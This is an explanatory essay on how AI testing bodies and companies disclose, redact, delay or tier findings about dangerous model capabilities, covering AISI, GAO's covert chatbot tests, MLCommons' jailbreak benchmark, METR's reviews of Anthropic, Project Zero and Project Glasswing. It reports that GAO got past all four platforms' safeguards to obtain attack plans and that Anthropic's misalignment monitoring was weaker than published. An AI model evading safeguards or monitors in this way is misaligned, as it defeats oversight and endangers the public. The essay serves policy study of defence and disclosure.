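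On May 20, AISI (2024) published its first technical post on leading models, covering their safeguards and their skills in hacking, chemistry, biology and autonomous action. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reports that AISI called the five models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow and said only that they came from major labs. Readers didn't know whether AISI had tested the latest versions.

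These pseudonyms would have stopped a casual misuser, because a name like Purple doesn't reveal which model to use. They offer less protection against a determined reader, who could easily list the candidates because there were few major labs in 2024. Five names can be matched to five colors in 120 ways, but a reader with public scores for the same models on a similar test could compare the two rankings to find the most likely match. Each extra score that officials publish under a pseudonym makes this easier. Averaging the scores of several models, as AISI and CAISI did with the American models in the Kimi K3 assessment, hides their identities better.

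AISI had stopped using colors in place of model names by spring 2026 at the latest. It named Mythos Preview in its April evaluation and put GPT-5.5 in the title of another, which described GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. Anthropic had already publicized Mythos Preview's hacking scores, so hiding the model's name would have kept little from misusers. It would also have prevented readers from using the evaluation to check Anthropic's claims.

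### Four platforms and four letters

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, named the AI platforms it tested but did not disclose which one produced which attack information. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (October 16, 2026) covers the four most used platforms as of April: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two produced information for a vehicle bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced information for attacking the electrical grid. Safeguards responded on all four platforms, but GAO got past them each time.

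GAO randomly assigned each platform a scenario and a letter from A to D, and reported its results by letter. This hides very little that a misuser needs, because all four platforms produced plans that GAO judged workable, and someone choosing among them has no reason to care which one was Platform B. The platforms' names didn't give misusers a useful lead either, since these were the most popular chatbots.

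The letters are more useful for preventing an unfair comparison. GAO tried only one scenario on each platform, chosen at random. If the results table had named the platforms, a newspaper could have reported that one company's chatbot plans bombings and another's plans blackouts, although a different random assignment might have switched the two. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) summarized the findings as applying to "four major AI platforms".

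Readers may still be able to work out which platforms some of the letters stand for. There are 24 ways to match the four names to the four letters. GAO printed a modified version of an image that Platform C had created. If one of the four platforms couldn't make such images at the time, readers could rule it out as Platform C, leaving 18 possible matches. GAO also printed comments from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, and any company that disputed a detail of its own test in those comments would reveal its letter.

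The redactions do more to prevent harm than the letters do. GAO re-created Platform B's attack timeline with parts removed, and showed a simulation of Platform D's map of targets. In its summary, GAO mentions that one plan named a specific convention center in a major city, but doesn't identify the center. The missing material is what Bostrom would call a data hazard, because someone could use it directly. A member of Congress can still see that the chatbot produced a real schedule rather than general remarks about terrorism.

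But the same redactions keep information from some defenders. A company that runs one of the substations in the plans would want to know, since a chatbot might suggest the same target to someone else. GAO would need to tell that company privately, because a public report would tell everyone.

GAO also included the fact that each platform took less than 12 hours to generate its plan, which might encourage a misuser. Congress needs to know this because a plan that took a team of experts six months would be much less alarming. It would be hard to publish this fact for legislators without also making it available to misusers.

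### MLCommons' pooled results

MLCommons, a non-governmental consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has given unusually full reasons for what it withholds. Its October 2026 benchmark tests how well eight open-weight systems keep refusing hazardous requests when users try to get around their safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) explain in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* how the consortium divided its material.

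| Subject | What MLCommons published | What it kept for authorized reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Each system | An overall grade and the drop in safe answers under attack | Results by hazard and by type of attack |
| Each hazard | Results pooled across the systems | Individual prompts and answers |
| The attacks | Pooled results for broad categories | The specific attacks, altered prompts and code |
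| The scoring | The rubric, the rules and measured error rates | The judging models, their prompts and their decision thresholds |

A pooled rate can hide large differences between systems. If the pooled rate of harmful answers for one hazard is 20%, all eight systems could have a rate of 20%, or one could have a rate of 90% and the other seven 10%. A misuser would want to know which system has the 90% rate, and so would a company about to install one of the systems for its customers. A developer can learn slightly more than either from the pooled rate, because if its own system has a rate of 6%, it can calculate that the other seven average 22%.

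The overall grades reduce this protection. A misuser can pick the system with the worst grade and guess that it also does badly on the hazard in question. Anyone can also download the systems and test them, though that takes more effort than reading a table.

In deciding what to release, MLCommons considered the worst realistic harm from each kind of material, not the typical harm. It assessed each hazard by:

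- how severe the harm could be
- its scale
- whether anyone could reverse it
- whether the content has a lawful purpose
- whether attackers mainly lack information or material resources
- how sophisticated the people likely to act on it are

MLCommons also treated every decision to publish as irreversible, because nobody can recall a published result. This is a good reason for caution, since the next version of a benchmark can include details that the last one left out. But withholding details can also have irreversible effects. If a company installs the system with the 90% rate in November and someone uses it to cause harm in December, publishing a more detailed table in January can't prevent that harm.

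The criteria still require judgment. Indiscriminate weapons received close scrutiny because the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and hard to contain, and because attackers need specialized knowledge. MLCommons expects never to publish more than pooled results for this hazard. Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny because it is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. But child-safety experts advised that results for each system would help organizations that respond to such abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them in future. Both hazards are extremely serious, but MLCommons did not report that any defenders had a use for detailed results on weapons.

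MLCommons did not publish those results this time because they weren't accurate enough. One of its member organizations suggested that there was an obligation to make such sensitive findings accurate, and MLCommons agreed to publish results for individual systems by hazard only with margins of error, which it couldn't yet calculate properly. Its automated judge still made more mistakes than the target allowed, and returned only a yes-or-no verdict on each answer. MLCommons had also built the attacks for each hazard from just 24 original prompts.

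The small number of prompts makes the measured rate of harmful answers imprecise. If a system gave harmful answers to 6 of 24 unrelated prompts, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 47%. Rewording the prompts produces more answers, but they still concern the same 24 requests. Using more prompts also wouldn't correct the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in ten, a system that never gave a harmful answer would appear to do so 10% of the time.

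An inaccurate ranking might not help misusers much, because it could lead them to the wrong model. It could do more damage to defenders, who might install an unsafe system, and to a developer whose system was wrongly ranked as dangerous. Measurement error can therefore justify withholding a result even when the risk of misuse doesn't. This reason should be temporary, because MLCommons plans to release most of the missing breakdowns once it can attach margins of error.

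The same criteria would allow more detail in official warnings about hacking than in warnings about biology, partly because hacking skills have many lawful uses in security testing. Testers and developers already do roughly this. AISI deals with the accuracy problem by reporting how many attempts a model made.

### When a shorter warning does more harm

Withholding details doesn't help much if the finding itself attracts misusers. The public expressions of concern that caught al-Zawahiri's attention contained almost no detail.

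Leaving out the details can make a warning do more harm than good. Suppose the bare news that a model is good at hacking adds 30 units of harm and prevents only 20, because security managers can't do much with it. Details about which kinds of network are at risk and what to fix first add another 10 units of harm but prevent another 60. The full warning then prevents a net 40 units, while the trimmed one causes a net 10, so officials who cut the details to be safe would have done better to publish everything or nothing.

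A working method for getting past a closed model's safeguards could help misusers a great deal, and the developer, the defender best placed to use it, can receive it privately. Officials should therefore cut details that mainly help attackers and keep those about limits and remedies, even when these are dull. For example, AISI's statement that its simulated network had no active defenders is useless for planning an attack, but a company needs it to decide how worried to be.

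Headlines and summaries often leave out these qualifications, as the Axios headline about OpenAI's biology warning did. A testing body can make the most important limit harder to omit by putting it in the same sentence as the finding.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Withholding details can also give readers the wrong impression. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It published a redacted version and gave a fuller one to METR, the testing group formerly called ARC Evals. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring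 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only Anthropic's public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. METR's review partly corrects this, because readers learn that the monitoring was weaker than they thought. They still can't see how bad the examples were or judge whether METR interpreted them fairly. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitoring system misses could help someone evade it.

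Under the terms of the review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company redacted nothing, and they made minor changes after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. Readers who know this can give the review more weight. If Anthropic had used its veto, they might never have learned that there was a review.

A public summary can also be literally accurate and still mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of Anthropic's report say about how much AI speeds up the company's research. The public version said research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure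 was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. A criminal probably couldn't use the difference between "not yet 2" and "1.97". A competitor might find it interesting, and so would anyone deciding whether governments should slow AI development.

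In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic's reasons for secrecy are that some safety information could be useful to malicious actors and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. A reader who sees only a redaction can't tell whether it protects the public or the company's business.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluators' honesty, but not their judgment, and could tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and says that METR's own investigation of an incident at OpenAI described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

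Her argument concerns the risk that people lose control of AI. It is less persuasive for biology, because the evidence that a model can help with a weapon may include the help itself. A testing body could therefore publish most of its evidence on deception and very little on pathogens without being inconsistent.

### Giving reasons for redactions

Readers can judge an incomplete report better if they know why information is missing and whether it mattered. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The company would see each report before publication and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the company couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether any redaction was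 material to the conclusions.

METR already does something like this. It states at the start of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. For the November review of Anthropic's research claims, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material.

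Such a statement covers only redactions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined an earlier Anthropic report, had no specific redactions to comment on. It relied heavily on non-public evidence but did not review the decision to leave that evidence out. A company can avoid redacting an awkward fact by never putting it in the report, so reviewers would have to check for missing evidence as well as deleted lines.

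Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter standard in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. It would apply to papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that conclude a model is safe enough or its safeguards are adequate. Authors would publish their evidence by default. If publishing it created a material risk, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine it instead, and the authors would publish a summary and justify the redactions. Reviewers could reject the authors' choice to withhold evidence, so that nobody could claim secrecy just to avoid scrutiny.

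Some evidence may be too dangerous to show even to a confidential panel, such as a live test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. The authors would then have to explain why they withheld it and make a weaker claim. They could mention the test as background, but not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or ready for release.

This rule makes sense for reassurances, since hidden evidence is a poor basis for telling people not to worry, but it is harder to apply to warnings. The evidence for the most alarming biological findings is often the least publishable, so officials would have to sound least certain about the gravest dangers. Officials who had watched a model help with weapons might say only that they "could not rule out" that it does, which is the wording Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. If people outside the testing body confidentially checked the evidence,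 officials could make the stronger statement without publishing that evidence.

The reasons given for redactions can reveal too much. If officials explain that they removed a paragraph because it describes a cheap way to make a particular toxin, they have told misusers that a cheap way exists. Officials could instead choose each reason from a short, fixed list, such as misuse risk, commercial secrecy, test security and unreliable measurement. An outsider could then see that a report had, say, two omissions to prevent misuse and nine to protect a company's business, and ask about the nine.

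## Delaying a warning and telling some people first

Delayed disclosure and tiered disclosure depend on each other. If AISI found that a model could break into hospital networks and told nobody for 60 days, hospitals would be as exposed on day 60 as on day 1, and some misusers might have found this capability by then. The delay helps only if AISI tells someone who can reduce the harm, such as the developer or the companies that make hospital software, and they use the 60 days to do it.

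Software security has combined the two for decades, so it offers the best evidence on how well this works.

### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a software flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has one of the best-documented versions. Google Project Zero (2019) describes the procedure, which now works like this:

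1. The finder sends a detailed technical description to the vendor, meaning the company or open-source project that has to write the fix.
2. The vendor has 90 days to get a fix to users. Project Zero may add up to 14 days if the vendor commits to finishing within them.
3. If the vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the fix.
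4. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details anyway.

The deadline is only seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

Project Zero sets deadlines after which it publishes security flaws, whether or not they have been fixed. It adopted them because its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. By July 2025, under the deadline policy, Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 flaws before users could get a fix. It also reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These figures come from the team that wrote the policy, and vendors may have sped up for other reasons.

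Project Zero argues that the few unfixed flaws it publishes give attackers little help, because a typical report covers only one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually have found another flaw. This argument is weaker now that AI models can build the rest. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model turned public notices of fixed flaws into working attacks without human help, work that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

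Long deadlines also give attackers more time to find the same flaw independently. Anthropic follows the usual 90-day deadline but plans to introduce a 30-day period for serious flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A slow vendor is more likely to miss the shorter deadline, which would leave its users exposed to a published flaw.

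### Project Zero's early announcements

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces a flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. It publishes the names of the vendor and product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details.

Willis (2025), who announced the trial, wants to shorten what Project Zero calls the upstream patch gap. The maker of a graphics chip might fix a flaw in its software quickly, but phone owners are exposed until phone manufacturers include the fix in their own updates. Manufacturers learn from an early announcement that a fix is coming and that they should ask the chip maker about it.

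Willis denies that announcing that a product has a flaw helps attackers, calling the announcement "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". All complicated software has flaws, so an attacker learns little from hearing that one exists. The announcement could still be an attention hazard, because an attacker might concentrate on the named product. Searching a product for flaws has also become cheaper. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD for under $20,000 and found several dozen problems.

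Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) raises two other objections. An announcement that doesn't say how severe a flaw is may cause needless panic, and Google benefits when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products. Project Zero's public list of flaws partly counters the second objection. On November 3, 2026, it included six reports, two of them from March 17, that had passed their deadlines without a fix. Five of the six concerned Google's own Pixel phones or its Android software.

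It is hard to check whether the trial is achieving its main aim. For about four in five of the flaws that Project Zero reported in 2026 and vendors have since fixed, the list marks the date when the fix first reached a user's device as unknown. The date is known for one flaw that Project Zero reported to Samsung in September 2025. Samsung fixed it after 36 days, and the fix reached a Galaxy S24 Ultra three weeks later. Google doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of whether early announcements shorten the delay between a fix and its arrival on users' devices.

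### What changes when the finding is an ability

A testing body could imitate the trial by announcing that it had found a serious hacking ability in a named model and would publish the results in 90 days. This would usually be a mistake. Announcing that a software flaw exists reveals little, because the danger is in the details. But misusers and competitors most want to know which model has a hacking ability, while the details include the limits and remedies that defenders need. The announcement would therefore give misusers most of what they could learn, and defenders would have to wait 90 days for the details.

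It is also unclear who should receive the private report, because no single patch can protect everyone against a general ability, and thousands of organizations may have to prepare separately. Project Zero can wait until 30 days after users get a patch, but AISI would have to guess when enough organizations were ready.

The release of an open-weight model sets a deadline that officials can't move. A simple formula shows how this limits a delay:

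Days exposed = day the defender hears + days needed to prepare − day misusers get the model

If the result is negative, the defender is ready in time. Suppose a hospital needs 20 days to prepare for a model whose weights come out on day 11. Moonshot gave about 11 days' notice for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The hospital is exposed for nine days if it hears on day 0, and for 99 days if it hears only after a 90-day delay.

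The 90-day timetable used for software fits AI models badly. For example, if AISI and CAISI had waited 90 days to publish their assessment of Kimi K3, it would have appeared on October 21, almost three months after the planned release of the weights and three days before Moonshot announced the model's successor.

Delaying a warning makes more sense for a closed model that the developer is holding back, because open-weight models take some months to catch up. Defenders can use those months if officials tell them about the model, though nobody can promise how long the lead will last.

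### A proposed reporting system for AI capabilities

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted the software procedure to AI after interviewing 66 experts. They call a capability dual-use if it poses a serious risk to security or public safety but may also help defenders. Under their proposal, whoever finds such a capability reports it to a coordinator, who tells defenders before the public hears about it.

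The finder could be the model's developer, an evaluator the developer hired, a government tester or an independent researcher. The coordinator, preferably an office in the US government, would receive reports through secure and legally protected channels, decide which ones matter and send them to the right people. Biological findings might go to the health department and companies that make DNA, and cyber findings to the agency that protects critical infrastructure. The developer would also be a defender, because it can restrict or secure the model.

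O'Brien and colleagues want to give defenders as much time as possible. They note that defenders have more time when misusers don't know a capability exists and have no access to a model that has it. The argument for silence relies on the same two facts, but O'Brien and colleagues use them to argue for giving defenders a head start.

In one of the proposal's scenarios, a company discovers partway through training that its model is far better than earlier ones at attacking critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, who alerts the cybersecurity agency. The agency confirms the result and informs the National Security Council, while the company tightens its security. Agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws in infrastructure so that operators can fix them. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

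The scenario optimistically assumes that defenders have a year, but Kimi K3 completed the same simulated attack as Mythos Preview about three months after AISI's report. The scenario also assumes that operators can fix flaws roughly as fast as the model finds them.

O'Brien and colleagues identify four places where the system could fail:

- **Evaluation.** Tests may miss a capability, and experts disagree about which capabilities are dangerous.
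- **Reporting.** Companies fear that the government will leak their secrets. A researcher who gets a model to produce nuclear secrets might even face prosecution for having them.
- **Coordination.** No US office had the task and the resources to collect reports and distribute them.
- **Defense.** Some dangers have no obvious owner. A health agency can prepare for a pathogen, but no agency has clear responsibility for a model that deceives its overseers.

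Vague definitions worsen both overreporting and underreporting. Companies worried about liability might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator with trivial cases. Others might report nothing because they can't tell whether the law would protect them. Researchers who don't know whom to tell may post their findings online instead.

The proposal also covers only American reporting, although several of the strongest open-weight models in 2026 came from China. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai would have no duty to warn an American coordinator, which might learn about their models on the same day as everyone else. The classified testing process that the US government set up in June 2026 resembles part of the proposal, but it is voluntary and covers only cyberattacks.

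### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a private version of this approach with Claude Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

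Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it. In the announcement, Anthropic told everyone else, including misusers, that the model was unusually good at hacking, but it limited access and withheld details of unfixed flaws. The partners kept an advantage after the announcement because they had the model.

The first group was mostly large technology companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were not well represented in it. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including some from those industries. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect over 100 million people. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools,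 so even the enlarged group covered well under 1% of them.

The partners quickly found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws in total, according to Anthropic's May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

Open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers, has had far fewer fixes. Anthropic gives these totals for its own scanning of such software up to November 2, 2026:

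| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the reported flaws. Outside reviewers had checked only 1,862 of the reports. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly, and some of those may be false alarms.

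*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is more critical. It counts 217 fixed flaws and only 15 new fixes since September, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings in the same period. The 217 may not be comparable with Anthropic's count of 629, because VulnCheck counted entries marked as fixed, whereas Anthropic includes any reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. VulnCheck also questions the high share of confirmed flaws. Anthropic admits that this share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, and says that the number of fixes is a more reliable measure.

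Neither count covers the whole project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public records leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and fix quietly. The open-source figures therefore understate how many flaws Glasswing has fixed, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

The results do show that telling the right people isn't enough if they lack the staff to respond. In May, when maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 most serious flaws reported to them, some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. A longer delay before publication would help those maintainers, but it would also give attackers with similar models more time to find the same flaws.

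### Proving a claim without revealing it

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, vendors had fixed less than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Anthropic couldn't safely publish the rest, but readers had little reason to believe in flaws they couldn't see. It therefore published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports on them.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can recover the file from its string or find a second file with the same string. The hashes in the April article are 224 bits long, which allows about 2.7 × 10^67 possible values.

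Anthropic could then make a claim in April that readers could check later:

1. It wrote a report on a flaw and calculated the report's hash.
2. It published the hash and kept the report secret.
3. After the vendor fixes the flaw, or at the latest 135 days after Anthropic reported it, Anthropic publishes the report.
4. Anyone can calculate the hash of the published report and check that it matches the one from April.

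A matching hash proves that Anthropic had that exact report in April, but not that the report was correct. Until publication, the file behind a hash could be anything, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that it could even be empty.

Someone could also cheat by publishing hashes of many doubtful reports and later revealing only the good ones. Anthropic's public ledger, which lists 7,349 hashes, makes this harder because the hash of a withdrawn finding stays in the ledger, labeled as withdrawn. Each entry starts with only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity after notifying the maintainer, and the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends.

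A testing body could use the same technique for a delayed warning. If AISI published the hash of its full report on the day it told the developer, readers could later verify that it hadn't softened the report under pressure. But AISI would need to add a long random string to the report before calculating the hash, because a short, predictable text is easy to work out from its hash. If the secret were only a rating from 1 to 5 in a standard sentence, anyone could hash all five possible sentences and see which one matched.

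The hash makes officials more accountable for a delay, but it does not make the delay safer. It would not help a hospital learn what to fix.

### Stages, levels and who decides

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, an early example of this approach in AI. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, fearing that people would use the larger ones to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also shared the larger versions early with a few research groups.

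Releasing GPT-2 in stages gave OpenAI time to look for misuse, but finding little misuse of a weaker version is poor evidence that a stronger one won't be misused. Other people could also cut the delay short by releasing a similar model. In August 2019, two computer science graduates released one the same size as the full GPT-2. Developers that hold back much more capable models today still face this problem.

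More recent proposals set out levels of disclosure in advance. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) suggests four levels for research on keeping AI systems under control. The right-hand column of the table shows these levels adapted to capability warnings.

| Level | What researchers release | Possible equivalent for a capability warning |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data, test methods and overall results | The full report |
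| L1, public with redactions | The same material without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details | Scores and limits, without the test questions |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, for approved outsiders who accept conditions | The full report for the developer and selected defenders |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for the delay now, and the material later | A notice with a publication date |

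Officials could disclose the same finding at several levels of detail. They might give the developer everything on day 0, tell hospitals and banks on day 10 which systems to protect, and publish a redacted report on day 30.

Navaie also says who should decide. For each restriction, a committee of at least three people would meet: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert in the subject. Claims that someone will use to justify releasing a model would need a formal body with permanent members and written minutes. The committee would record:

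- who could misuse the material, and how
- how likely and how serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or controlled access could reduce it
- which level applies
- when the committee will reconsider

The committee members would sign a public record of their decision, which anyone could challenge. A second committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would then review the restriction. This would make it hard for an institution to hide an embarrassing result by vaguely citing security.

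But the procedure could be too slow for a warning about an open-weight model due out in 11 days. A testing body could agree on default levels and appoint the committee in advance, so that its members only had to discuss exceptions. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also favor tiered disclosure, and they count the roles and oversight of institutions among the field's open questions.

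### The risk of leaks

The more people officials tell, the more likely it is that someone will leak the finding. If each organization has a 1% chance of leaking and they act independently, then:

Chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99^n

If each organization warned early has an independent 1% chance of leaking the warning, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% for 12 organizations, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200. The risk of leaks is one reason Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports early with companies that use the affected software. It says that such sharing has led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Restricting access to a model carries a similar risk, as the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview showed.

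Security measures can lower each organization's chance of a leak. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which files, and giving people only the information their role requires. These measures are meant for outside evaluators but would work equally well for a bank that received an early warning. If they cut the risk per organization from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak among 200 organizations would fall from 87% to 18%.

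The damage from a leak depends on what the officials would otherwise have done. If they would have published on day 0, a leak on day 20 still leaves the selected defenders with a 20-day head start they wouldn't have had. If they would have stayed silent, the leak adds the full risk of a public warning. A leak may also reach misusers before it reaches most defenders, so officials should have a public version ready to release as soon as one occurs.

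### Small organizations wait longest

Officials and companies usually tell large organizations first, because they are easy to identify and an attack on them would affect many people. A rural clinic or a small manufacturer is warned only when the public is, though it may need more time to prepare.

The best reply is that small organizations mostly use software made by others. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a clinic that uses Windows gets the fix even if it has never heard of Glasswing. Anthropic gives this as a reason for starting with companies whose software many others depend on.

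But the clinic has to install the update. Attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix, so the clinic may be in more danger just after the update's release than before it. The clinic would benefit more from automatic updates than from an earlier briefing.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software need a different kind of help. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free, regular scans, which began in October, for projects that sign up. The scans give small projects access to the strongest models' findings, but somebody still has to check them. VulnCheck says that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they had received through the service. A fund described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*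 may be more useful. It offers $35 million in credits to organizations that help maintainers, partly for fixing flaws in widely used projects.

### The advantage for insiders

Early knowledge is also commercially valuable. Security companies with access to Mythos Preview, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, could improve their products before competitors without access. JPMorganChase could protect itself earlier than other banks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that OpenAI was using a similar two-tier system. Such lobbying is likely to favor organizations with good connections over those with the most urgent need.

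Some advantage is unavoidable because the arrangement is meant to give defenders a head start. The partners initially had to keep their findings private, but ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic later let them publish, which reduced the advantage somewhat. In October the company also let qualifying security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, which is fairer than relying on invitations.

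Project Zero limits the advantage Google gets from learning about flaws early. Normally only the team and a few engineers working with it can read a report before publication, unless the flaw is in a Google product. A testing body could similarly restrict an early warning to the security staff of the company receiving it, and forbid that company to trade on the warning or use it in sales.

Someone still has to choose the recipients. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might be ideal for this kind of work in the medium term. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, which would make favoritism easier to spot. A single government wouldn't necessarily choose more fairly, as the White House's September request to keep new models from the British testers suggests.
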